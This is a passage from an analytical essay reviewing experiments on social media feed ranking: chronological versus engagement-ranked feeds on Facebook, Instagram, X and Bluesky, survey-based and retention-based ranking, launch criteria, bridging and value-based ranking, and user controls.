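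Some behaviour also agrees with what people say they want, so the choice isn't really between words and behaviour. In Epstein and colleagues' data, following an account and reposting both matched what people said they valued, while replying didn't. Subscribing to a newspaper is behaviour too, and polarising articles didn't increase it. The actions that agree best with what people say seem to be the ones they are likely to have thought about, as one would expect if Kleinberg and colleagues are right about the two selves. Someone who replies in anger may have thought hard about the reply but not about whether they wanted to see the post.

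In the model with two selves, time spent can stay the same while the user's benefit changes a great deal. For example, the session with five wanted posts and three unwanted ones was worth 2, while a session with seven wanted posts and one unwanted one is just as long and is worth 6. Judge Boasberg took Facebook's experiment with friends' posts as evidence against surveys because time spent hardly changed, but that result is compatible with users benefiting more, the same or less. To find out which, Facebook would have had to ask the people in the experiment or wait to see whether they kept coming back.

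## What happens when engagement ranking is switched off or altered?

In February 2018, a month after Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", one of its researchers turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users. The results became public in 2021, when *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

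People whose feed ranking was switched off scrolled for longer, looking for something interesting, but engaged much less with posts. Meaningful social interactions fell by 20%, and people hid 50% more posts. The number of sessions was already declining when the researcher wrote the report, while the test was still running. Facebook had kept the first layer of its ranking, which screens for harmful and low-quality content, but its measures of such content still "shot through the roof".

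Facebook also earned more with ranking switched off, because people who scroll further see more ads. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) takes this as evidence that profit doesn't drive all of Facebook's decisions, since the company kept its ranking anyway. But a short-term rise in revenue doesn't show that a change would be profitable in the long run. Bing's revenue also rose when a bug gave people poor search results, and Techdirt acknowledges that annoyed users might eventually leave Facebook.

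Two of the other results are weaker evidence against an unranked feed than they seem. The 50% rise in hidden posts could simply reflect people seeing 50% more posts, and the published accounts don't give the number they saw. Meaningful social interactions were also almost certain to fall, because Facebook had just designed its ranking to increase them. Kantrowitz points out that losing some of those exchanges might not be a bad thing, given how angry they made people.

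People in the test saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on one, so they weren't getting a simple list of their friends' latest posts either. Facebook's software collected these posts as candidates and relied on the ranking to hide most of them, so switching it off gave people a feed that nobody had designed for them to read.

### Three months in chronological order

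A larger public test took place during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a three-month study that gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with people who kept the ranked one. The study was part of a collaboration with Meta, which supplied the data, though the researchers told Fortune (2023) that Meta had no control over their findings.

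People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

So the chronological feed was better on one measure of quality and worse on another. Facebook's ranking promotes posts that people will probably react to, which can favour rude ones, but it also demotes sources that the company considers unreliable. A chronological feed does neither, which probably explains the mixed result.

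In a separate test by the same collaboration, removing reshares made Facebook's feed more reliable but reduced clicks and reactions. People also saw less political news, according to Fortune.

The chronological feed didn't significantly change people's political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, was careful to say in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* that the team "didn't detect any changes on those outcomes". Three months at the end of a heated campaign may also be a bad time to look for changes of mind. These results are about attitudes, and people can go on disliking the other party and still have more civil exchanges, or fewer exchanges of any kind.

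### Turning X's ranking on and off

The 2020 study took ranking away from people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also gave ranking to X users who had been using the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 4,965 American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had used For You before the study and a quarter had used Following, so the researchers could test both switching ranking off and switching it on.

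| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Overall engagement with X, in standard deviations | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Share using X at least as much as before | 82.1%, against 76.8% without the switch | 78.9%, against 80.5% without the switch |
| Views on policy and current events | More conservative | No detectable change |
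| Accounts followed | More conservative activists | No detectable change |
| Affective polarisation | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The engagement figures come from participants' own answers, not from X's logs. They suggest that ranking makes people use X more, and that switching it on changes use more than switching it off does. The difference between these two effects is small compared with the margins of error, though, and may be due to chance.

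The difference is much clearer for political views, and Gauthier and colleagues offer a good explanation. The ranked feed introduced people to new accounts, and some people followed them. The researchers found that in these users' chronological feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never been switched to ranking. Someone who leaves For You still follows these accounts, so switching the ranking off doesn't undo its influence. This may be why the 2020 study found no effect on attitudes.

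The two groups might also have differed from the start. People have to choose the chronological feed on X, and those who do may want more control over what they read and respond differently to losing it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't adjust for personality.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11% compared with 27%), and larger shares from political activists (27% compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% compared with 42%). The typical post had 56 comments in the ranked feed and 3 in the chronological one.

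That last difference could matter a great deal for conversation. The author of a post with three comments has a fair chance of reading a new one, but would probably miss the fifty-seventh comment on a busier post. Some of the gap arises because the newest posts have had less time to collect comments. The study also didn't measure whether the comments were friendly or whether anyone answered them.

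### Instagram's warning

In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch off Instagram's ranking, and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Mosseri was there to launch a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). Australia was considering rules that would let people opt out of ranking.

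Neither account of the briefing cites data that outsiders could check. "As much as 50%" is the top of a range, so the average fall could be much smaller, and the figure might describe only one country, one kind of user or one kind of engagement. Nobody can tell how much of the fall the chronological feed caused without knowing whether Instagram assigned people to it or let them choose it.

The direction is easy to believe, because Guess and colleagues also found that time and activity on Instagram fell sharply. The size is possible too. In Meta's own experiment, people without Reels spent about a third less time on Instagram than people with them (1 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 0.68), and a chronological feed of followed accounts removes both recommended videos and the ranking of everything else.

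Constantin objects that Mosseri describes no harm to users, only less engagement and less time spent, which is what the Australian legislators want. This is a fair answer to Mosseri's point about usage, but it doesn't address his claim about satisfaction. If people say they are less satisfied with a chronological feed, that is evidence about what they want, not just about Instagram's income. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the survey question, the number of people it asked and how it picked them.

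### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

Outside researchers can now change a platform's ranking without its help. A browser extension intercepts posts before they reach a participant's screen, sends them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment that used this method with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model flagged posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down some people's feeds and up other people's.

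People's feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100 when they saw less hostility, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more. The shift is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and the rest of the campaign continued during it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which began with a competition for researchers to propose better rankings. The team chose three entries, added two rankings of its own, and tested all five on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

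Two of the rankings only reordered what people would have seen anyway. One moved up "bridging" posts and comments, which showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material. A third ranking replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes, such as a liberal's post taking a typically conservative position. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 reliable and politically varied outlets, on subjects the person already followed, up to 15% of the feed.

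Averaged over all five, the results were small:

| Measure | Effect of the new rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Gap in warmth between own party and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Reported experiences on social media | 0.038 standard deviations worse |

Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time spent on X. This is surprising because platforms have spent years increasing that time, so outside changes might be expected to reduce it. An earlier field experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had also provided causal evidence that toxic content attracts more engagement, which suggested that moving it down would reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform hasn't necessarily reached the point where any further benefit to society must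 hurt its business.

That conclusion is reasonable, but people in Facebook's 2018 test spent longer scrolling because they couldn't find what they wanted, and an extra 19 seconds on X could have the same cause. The extension also changed and timed the feed only on computers, whereas most people read social media mainly on their phones. If someone disliked the altered feed and switched to a phone, the experiment would record less time even though their total time hadn't changed.

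The fall in hostility between parties was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten outcomes the team had planned to examine. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but the chance of three, the number the team found, would be about 1%. The fall in hostility is also close to the two points that Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method, so it is probably real.

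Participants' worse experiences came mainly from two rankings, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and uncomfortable posts are unpleasant to read, and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, more than the average, with no significant decline in people's experiences. It is the most promising of the five for improving conversation, because it changed how people in the feed were talking to each other while keeping the same people in it.

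The team also recorded 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, about one for every 160 of the 196 million items they saw. The main results concern feelings, time and experiences, and do not show whether participants' own writing became more civil.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, over the eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). They recruited 2,000 active users and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third used a modified ranking that reduced the influence of the accounts engagement ranking usually amplifies too much.

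Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* explains that the third feed only made a few very prominent users less visible, without looking for offensive posts or trying to balance political views. This change directly addresses the problem Hindman and colleagues found on Facebook, where 3% of users produced about half of the engagement that the ranking learned from.

The engagement feed amplified toxic political posts and posts full of moral outrage about other groups, and the modified feed showed fewer of both. In a follow-up, people who had used the engagement feed were worse at judging what other users considered acceptable and overestimated the hostility between parties, according to MediaCat's *Study*. This could affect conversation even among people who never post anything toxic, because someone who thinks everybody on the other side is furious has less reason to ask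 them a friendly question.

Northwestern University says that the new feed reduced toxic content without hurting people's overall experience of the platform. *Detox for social media*, from the university's Institute for Policy Research, goes further and says the feed made social media more enjoyable. The first description is safer, since a feed can leave people's experience unharmed without improving it.

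Only the participants could see these feeds, so people posting on Bluesky weren't writing for any of them. The experiment therefore isolates what each ranking selects from the same supply of posts. It doesn't test how people would post if Bluesky gave everyone the engagement feed, though they would presumably learn to write angrier posts.

### Usage against quality

These results can be put side by side, though each study measured quality in its own way.

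| Change to the feed | Usage | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, almost no ranking (2018) | More scrolling, 20% less meaningful interaction, declining sessions | More hidden posts and more low-quality content |
| Facebook, chronological (2020) | Substantially less time and activity | Less incivility, more from untrustworthy sources |
| Instagram, chronological (2020) | Substantially less time and activity | More from untrustworthy sources |
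| Facebook, no reshares (2020) | Fewer clicks and reactions | Less from untrustworthy sources |
| X, chronological (2023) | Slightly less engagement, possibly by chance | More news, fewer political activists |
| Instagram, chronological (Mosseri's claim, 2026) | Up to 50% less engagement | Much lower satisfaction |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, five new rankings (2024–25) | Seconds a day less on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Slightly less hostility between parties, slightly worse experiences |

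Switching ranking off generally reduces usage, which is strong evidence for the critics' first claim, that engagement ranking makes people use these platforms more. The evidence on quality is much more mixed. Critics can cite the fall in incivility on Facebook, and the companies the unreliable sources and the complaints.

Altering engagement ranking seems to involve a better trade-off than switching it off. Some altered rankings reduced hostility, and time spent changed by only seconds. But a researcher's extension that works on one of a person's several devices is a much weaker treatment than a new feed on all of them, so both the benefits and the drawbacks might be larger if a platform adopted the change. Facebook's own "bad for the world" test, which altered the real ranking, improved the feed but reduced sessions enough that the company chose a weaker version.

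### Why a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a good one

Critics of engagement ranking, including Haugen, often propose a chronological feed instead. Researchers have used it as the comparison because it is simple and already exists. But Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes from the 2020 results that chronological feeds may not improve social media.

Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, which makes the results hard to interpret. It removes ranking by predicted engagement, but also the demotion of spam and unreliable sources, the limits on how many posts one author can have near the top, and any preference for close friends. On some platforms it also removes recommended posts. If the result is worse, the loss of quality controls may be the cause, and rewarding posts that provoke replies may still have been harmful.

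Chronological order also has a strong bias of its own, towards whoever posts most often. Suppose a person follows 90 friends who each post twice a week and 10 brands that each post three times a day. The friends write 180 posts a week and the brands write 210. The brands are a tenth of the accounts but more than half of the feed. This is Mosseri's complaint, and the X experiment gives it some support, since news organisations took up more than twice as much of the chronological feed as of the ranked one. (Many people follow news organisations because they want news, of course.)

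Finally, a chronological feed depends on which accounts a person follows, and people chose those accounts while a ranking was sorting the posts for them. Someone who comfortably follows 800 accounts when the software hides most of their posts might have stopped at 100 if every post had appeared. A fair test of chronological order would give people time, and perhaps some help, to revise their lists first.

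So a poor result for the chronological feed shows only that some sorting is better than none, not that engagement ranking is good. The Bluesky experiment is more informative because it compared engagement ranking with both a chronological feed and another way of sorting.

### What would happen if everyone switched?

In nearly all of these experiments, only the participants' feeds changed. The blogger squidgetx, who used to work at a social media company, recalls an internal report there that praised ranking on the basis of a test like Facebook's. People without ranking had spent less time on the service, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful ones. squidgetx wasn't persuaded, because ranking had for years let authors publish huge numbers of mediocre posts without penalty, knowing the software would pick out the best. Switching it off for a few people exposed them to all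 the rest, much of which might never have been written if nobody's feed had been ranked.

Constantin makes the same argument about brands on Instagram, which learned to post constantly because the ranked feed rewarded them. This is a good reason to doubt the size of Mosseri's figure. But a universal chronological feed might not make brands post less. In the example above, each brand has about 5% of the feed. A brand that doubled its output would get about 10%, however dull the extra posts were, whereas on X's ranked feed an author's second post keeps only 62.5% of its score. Chronological order would discourage constant posting only if enough people unfollowed the brands that posted most.

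Another problem is that an experiment that switches only some users to a chronological feed can understate the effect on replies. Suppose a ranked feed shows people 80% of their close friends' posts, while a chronological one, read in short visits, shows them 20%. If only Ana switches, she sees fewer of her friends' posts and replies to them less often, but her friends still see 80% of hers and reply as usual. If everyone switched, her friends would also reply to her less. The experiment would miss this second drop, which is half of the damage to her conversations.

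The error can also go the other way. If a ranking shows mostly strangers, as Nikita Bier said X's did before July 2026, a chronological feed might show Ana more of her friends. Testing it on her alone would miss the replies she would get if her friends' feeds also changed and showed them her posts. In both cases, the individual experiments measure what people read much better than who replies to them.

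Mosseri also argued, according to Hutchinson, that removing ranking would hurt creators who rely on Instagram to find an audience. No test on a sample of viewers could confirm this, because the prediction is about what would happen if everyone switched. It is probably right for creators whom the software recommends to strangers. But a photographer whose followers rarely see her pictures because recommended videos fill their feeds could benefit.

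Facebook came closer to testing everyone at once when it split its feed in six countries, moving posts from businesses, publishers and celebrities to a separate "Explore" feed and leaving the main one largely to friends. It ended the experiment in March 2018 after users reported being less satisfied (Fortune, 2018). Because friends and publishers in those countries all had the new feeds, the result is harder to dismiss than one from a test on scattered individuals. However, having two separate feeds is inconvenient in itself, and a few months may not have been long enough for friends to start posting more.

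Stray and colleagues expect their altered rankings to work better if a whole platform adopts them, because readers would become less hostile and share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have more reason to write constructively. Authors do respond to such incentives, as the Polish and Spanish parties did when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. But authors could also learn to imitate the qualities that the software rewards. For example, if a classifier rewarded compassion and personal stories, many authors would soon start their posts with a touching anecdote.

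### Who took part?

Most of these experiments studied people who already used the platforms regularly. YouGov contacted 13,265 people for the X study, and the researchers turned away 3,434 who used X less than several times a month or not at all. The researchers expect smaller effects for irregular users, who see less of the feed. Stray and colleagues recruited people who used the three platforms on a computer, and kept only those who left the extension installed for at least a week. The Bluesky participants were also active users.

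Limiting the experiment to regular users makes sense for studying political attitudes, because a feed can't have much effect on someone who never opens it. But it leaves out the people who matter most to the argument about occasional users. A person who visits X twice a month might barely notice a change in tone but come back much more often if the first post were better, and an experiment on regular users can't detect that.

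Differences among regular users are also hard to detect, and Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to compare types of user reliably. People who had chosen X's chronological feed before the study used the site slightly more often than the rest, so the results of switching ranking on come from a slightly more active group.

Facebook's 2018 test probably had the best mixture of users, if the company picked its 0.05% at random, but its published results are totals and averages. A 20% fall in meaningful interactions could mean that everyone commented a fifth less, or that a few prolific commenters lost interest while most people carried on as before. The fall in sessions could likewise come from regulars who opened Facebook eight times a day instead of ten, or from occasional visitors who stopped coming. Facebook could have separated regulars from occasional visitors by their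 number of visits in the month before the test, then compared sessions and comments within each group.

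## What else could a feed optimise, and at what cost?

Most ranked feeds score a post by adding up predicted actions, so the simplest way to change what a feed optimises is to add another prediction to the sum. The new prediction can be of what a person would say about the post if asked, rather than of an action.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

Platforms get these opinions by putting a short question under a small random share of posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. But Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* concludes that few platforms use surveys to optimise feeds directly, because the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Both could be right, since companies that attend a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably keener than most on those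 alternatives.

People answer surveys about very few of the posts they might see, so the company has to predict the missing answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and converts each rating to a yes or a no. It then trains a small model to predict whether a viewer's answer would be a yes, using mainly the large ranking model's existing predictions, such as the chance that the viewer will like or share the video.

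A few thousand answers a day are enough because the small model reuses those predictions. The large model has already learned each person's behaviour from an enormous number of recorded actions, so the small one only has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with satisfaction. It might learn, for example, that people are often dissatisfied with videos they watch to the end but would never share. It can then score every video for every viewer, including viewers who have never answered a survey.

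Of the videos that Facebook's earlier rule of thumb identified as matching someone's interests, only 48% really did, compared with 63% for the survey model. The survey model also found 66% of all the matching videos, up from 45%. In a test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept coming back, but doesn't give a figure.

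These predictions are poor guides to any single post. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2²). That can still be enough to improve the average quality of a long feed.

A survey also has to reach a representative group of users. If a platform picks posts at random as people view them, heavy users will give most of the answers because they view the most posts. Meta gives some answers more weight to correct for this and for people who ignore the survey.

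The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Workshop participants said that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose questions that produce the answers they want. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Facebook's test of demoting posts that users called bad for the world therefore reflected the company's judgement as well as its users'.

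### Asking people whether they will come back

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Meta's researchers have since published some. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions about recommended videos, using about 199,000 answers from 18 countries. One asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, and another asked whether it was worth their time. The third, which was new, asked how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it.

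The researchers tried to predict who would come back the next day, first from recorded behaviour alone and then with one survey answer added. Each number below is the chance that the model would give a higher probability of returning to a person who came back than to a person who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | All users | Users with little recorded activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
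| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Behaviour and "likely to return" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Behaviour and "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Behaviour and "matches your interests" | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the new question helped significantly. Bakhshi and colleagues say that it helped most with users who have little recorded activity, which would make it especially useful for occasional users and newcomers. The measure in the table supports this, but the share of correct predictions rose by five percentage points for all users and by only three for those with little recorded activity.

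The result may be compatible with Facebook's success in using the interest question to improve retention on Reels, although the two seem to conflict. A person's opinion of one video may barely predict whether they will return tomorrow, but a whole feed of better-matched videos could still bring them back.

To use the new question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict the answer for any viewer and video. Let p be the predicted chance of a positive answer. The system then adjusts each video's score:

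- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

With invented settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.8 gains 0.1, one with p = 0.6 stays where it is, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.1. Middle values of p cause no change, which keeps uncertain predictions from affecting the feed.

In a 14-day test, this raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large (±0.026). Likes rose by 0.17%, reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. The change therefore improved the feed without reducing usage over those two weeks, but Bakhshi and colleagues say they haven't shown any longer-run benefit to users.

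Facebook's "bad for the world" test had the opposite effect on sessions, possibly because it asked users a different question. Asking users about coming back identifies posts that are bad for both them and the company. It gives the company no reason to demote a post that users consider harmful but would happily return for.

### Does retention bring back the marginal user?

Cunningham and colleagues define retention as the active choice to use a platform, measured by daily active users, monthly active users or sessions. A company that optimises for retention may therefore be maximising the same count that Vendrov blamed for making apps worse, even though retention sounds like a more responsible goal than clicks. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in it.

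In a recent example, *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes how Pinterest linked each picture people saved to their later visits, then used this to rank pictures higher if they were likely to bring people back. The number of active users rose by 0.1%. That total doesn't show whether the extra users were regulars or people who had almost stopped visiting, which matters a great deal here.

Counting sessions is better than counting active users in this respect. Someone who visits on 98% of days can hardly add to the daily count of active users, but can open the app nine times a day instead of eight. Suppose heavy users in the invented service open it eight times on each day they visit, and occasional users once. A 1% rise in everyone's sessions would add 7,840 sessions a day from heavy users and 900 from occasional ones, so a company that counts sessions would have good reason to keep its heavy users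 happy.

Personalised ranking also reduces the conflict, because each person's feed can follow their own predicted answers. The conflict remains for decisions that apply to everyone, such as how large to make α and β.

All three of Meta's questions are about the video, which is a bigger problem for conversation. A friend's dull photo may start an exchange that both people enjoy, yet few would say they will return to the app for more photos like it. A company that wants better exchanges needs to ask about the exchange. Facebook did something like this in 2019, when it asked people whether a comment was high or low quality and trained a model on their answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, comments that people rated highly involved less bullying and incivility.

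### Changing the rule for launches

A company can also leave its ranking alone and change how it decides which new versions to launch. The hypothetical change described earlier brought in 9,000 more occasional users a day, lost 1,000 heavy users, and made the remaining heavy users write 10% fewer replies per visit. Whether the company would launch it depends on what it measures.

| What the company counts | Effect of the change | Verdict |
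| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily active users | +4% | Launch |
| Heavy users active each day | −1% | Probably launch |
| Daily users, weighted by how much each group used to write | +0.1% | Launch |
| Replies by heavy users | −11% | Reject |
| All replies | −9% | Reject |

The easiest rule to adopt is to split the results by how often people visited before the test, because the company already has that data. But the split results have to include replies as well as visits. Many teams would accept losing 1% of heavy users' visits to gain 10% more visits from occasional users.

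Weighting people by their contribution fails in this case, although it seems a more direct remedy. Before the change, a heavy user wrote about 9.2 replies per visit and an occasional user 1.1. With those weights, the extra occasional users count for 10,000 and the missing heavy users for about 9,200, so the change still passes. The weights are based on how much people used to write, so they miss most of the damage, which comes from people who still visit but write less.

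Counting replies would detect the damage, but it repeats the mistake Facebook made with meaningful social interactions, since an insult counts as much as a joke. Limiting the loss of replies between people who follow each other would be safer, because they have at least chosen each other's company. Suppose the company rejects any change that reduces such replies by more than 1%. If they fell by 9% here, like replies in general, the company would have to give up 8,000 daily users, or about 4% of the total, which is a large loss for a growing company.

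An ordinary A/B test can support this rule only if the company counts the replies that people in the test send, rather than the replies they receive. Small losses can add up, so the company would also need a limit on the total loss, measured against a holdback. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most platforms don't run holdbacks for longer than a business quarter.

More rules also produce more false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Teams would soon learn to argue for overriding the warnings unless the company kept the list short.

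In 2020, Facebook had a rule against launching changes that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Cunningham and colleagues list quality among the metrics that typically inform launches. They also describe a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than the average across all users.

It is less clear how much companies would learn by analysing results separately for regular and occasional users. Several platforms told the workshop that the two groups often respond very differently, while others said that most changes affect all groups in about the same proportion. The contribution weights and the limit on replies between users who follow each other are only proposals here. Some companies may already use similar rules, but they rarely publish their launch criteria.

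### Ranking by values, or by agreement between opponents

Instead of predicting a reaction, software can rank a post by what it expresses. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model label posts on X for the same 19 basic values that appeared in the audit by Epstein and colleagues. Each value gets a weight, which is positive if the user wants more of it and negative if they want less:

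score = sum of (weight of each value × how strongly the post expresses it)

Someone who gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −1 would see a neighbour's offer of help move up in their feed and a boast about crushing a rival move down. In the underlying theory, some values conflict, so a user who raises the weights of several values at once may be making incompatible requests.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers set the weight of each value from a questionnaire or let participants set it with controls. Participants then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and were asked to identify the one ranked by values. They could do this, though less easily when the ranking combined more values.

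The value-ranked feeds ordered posts very differently from X's. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, which is much easier than getting them to want to read it every day. A person might correctly identify the feed full of caring posts and find it tedious. The experiments therefore don't show how much less people would use such a feed, if at all. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or a government could use the method to impose its own values on everybody.

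Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, and it doesn't require anyone to choose values. In a simplified version, the software scores each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less.

| Post | Approval among drivers | Approval among cyclists | Average | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provocative opinion about cyclists | 75% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
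| Plan for a safer junction | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 30% |

A feed that ranks by average approval puts the provocative opinion first, while a bridging feed puts the junction plan first. To get attention on a bridging feed, an author has to write something the other side can accept, which is a much better incentive than the Polish and Spanish parties faced on Facebook.

Twitter used this principle for Birdwatch, now Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts. The system favours notes that get support from raters on both sides of whatever question most divides them. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that people rated these notes as more helpful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook study in 2020 similarly found that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience came with less bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Sparkable,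 a small non-profit platform, ranks its whole feed by agreement between people who have previously disagreed.

The evidence on usage comes mainly from the experiment by Stray and colleagues. Its bridging rankings were based on the wording of posts rather than on who approved of them. The version that also demoted hostile posts reduced polarisation without making people's experiences significantly worse, and time spent barely changed.

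Bridging works best on subjects that people dispute. Cyclists arranging a Sunday ride will get no approval from drivers, so a feed that ranked everything by the lower of the two groups' approval figures would rank their post low. Most conversation between friends likewise involves no dispute. A platform would have to limit bridging to contested subjects or give it a small weight among many others. Either way, it would do little for people who complain that they never see their friends' posts.

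### Letting users decide

Companies that struggle to work out what people want from a feed could let them choose for themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls preferences that users express through controls the most robust evidence of long-term value. This evidence is usually missing because, on most platforms, at most a few percent of people use any ranking control other than the follow button. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find and prompting people to use them.

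A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed if the company uses their responses to predict what others would dislike. In 2022, Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. It trained a model to predict when someone would dislike a post, using signals such as clicks on the small X that hides it. Adding that prediction to the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Survey results also improved, by 3.9% on whether posts helped people understand political issues and by 4.3% on whether they led to useful political discussions.

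In June 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, doubted that people could express what they want through sliders. Roboin reports that Bier also said his team hadn't solved a second problem, which is that X might not be able to build a matching feed even if people expressed their wishes perfectly.

Instagram has released a simpler control called "Your Algorithm", which it introduced for Reels in December 2025. It shows people the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them ask for more or less of each. This makes it easy to remove an unwanted topic but, like X's topic sliders, does little to help people see more of their friends' posts.

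*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people want custom feeds but have difficulty expressing their preferences because they don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand. The researchers' solution resembles the conversation a librarian has with a reader to work out what they are really looking for.

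In their experiment, 400 people first described an ideal feed in their own words. Some then answered a language model's interview questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post welcome or unwelcome. The others got similar written instructions and revised their descriptions alone. The system turned each description into a feed of real Bluesky posts.

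Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% were neutral. Among those with a preference, 62% chose the interview feed. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were almost evenly split, so the questions seem to have helped, not just the extra time. The interview helped most when the first description was vague.

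Participants compared the interview feed with their own first attempt, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer it to the engagement-ranked feed they already use. Nearly a third preferred the version from before the interview, which supports some of Bier's doubts. Popowski and colleagues found no significant burden or frustration, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study. In 2024, workshop participants had already wondered whether users who ignore a simple button would write full sentences to an AI assistant.

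Even a perfect personal feed changes only what its owner reads, and makes the owner's posts no more visible to friends.

### Defaults and the law

Few people turn on an optional setting, so the default matters more than offering a choice. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when doing so was optional. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden, almost 50 times as high a share, and the rest switched them back on.

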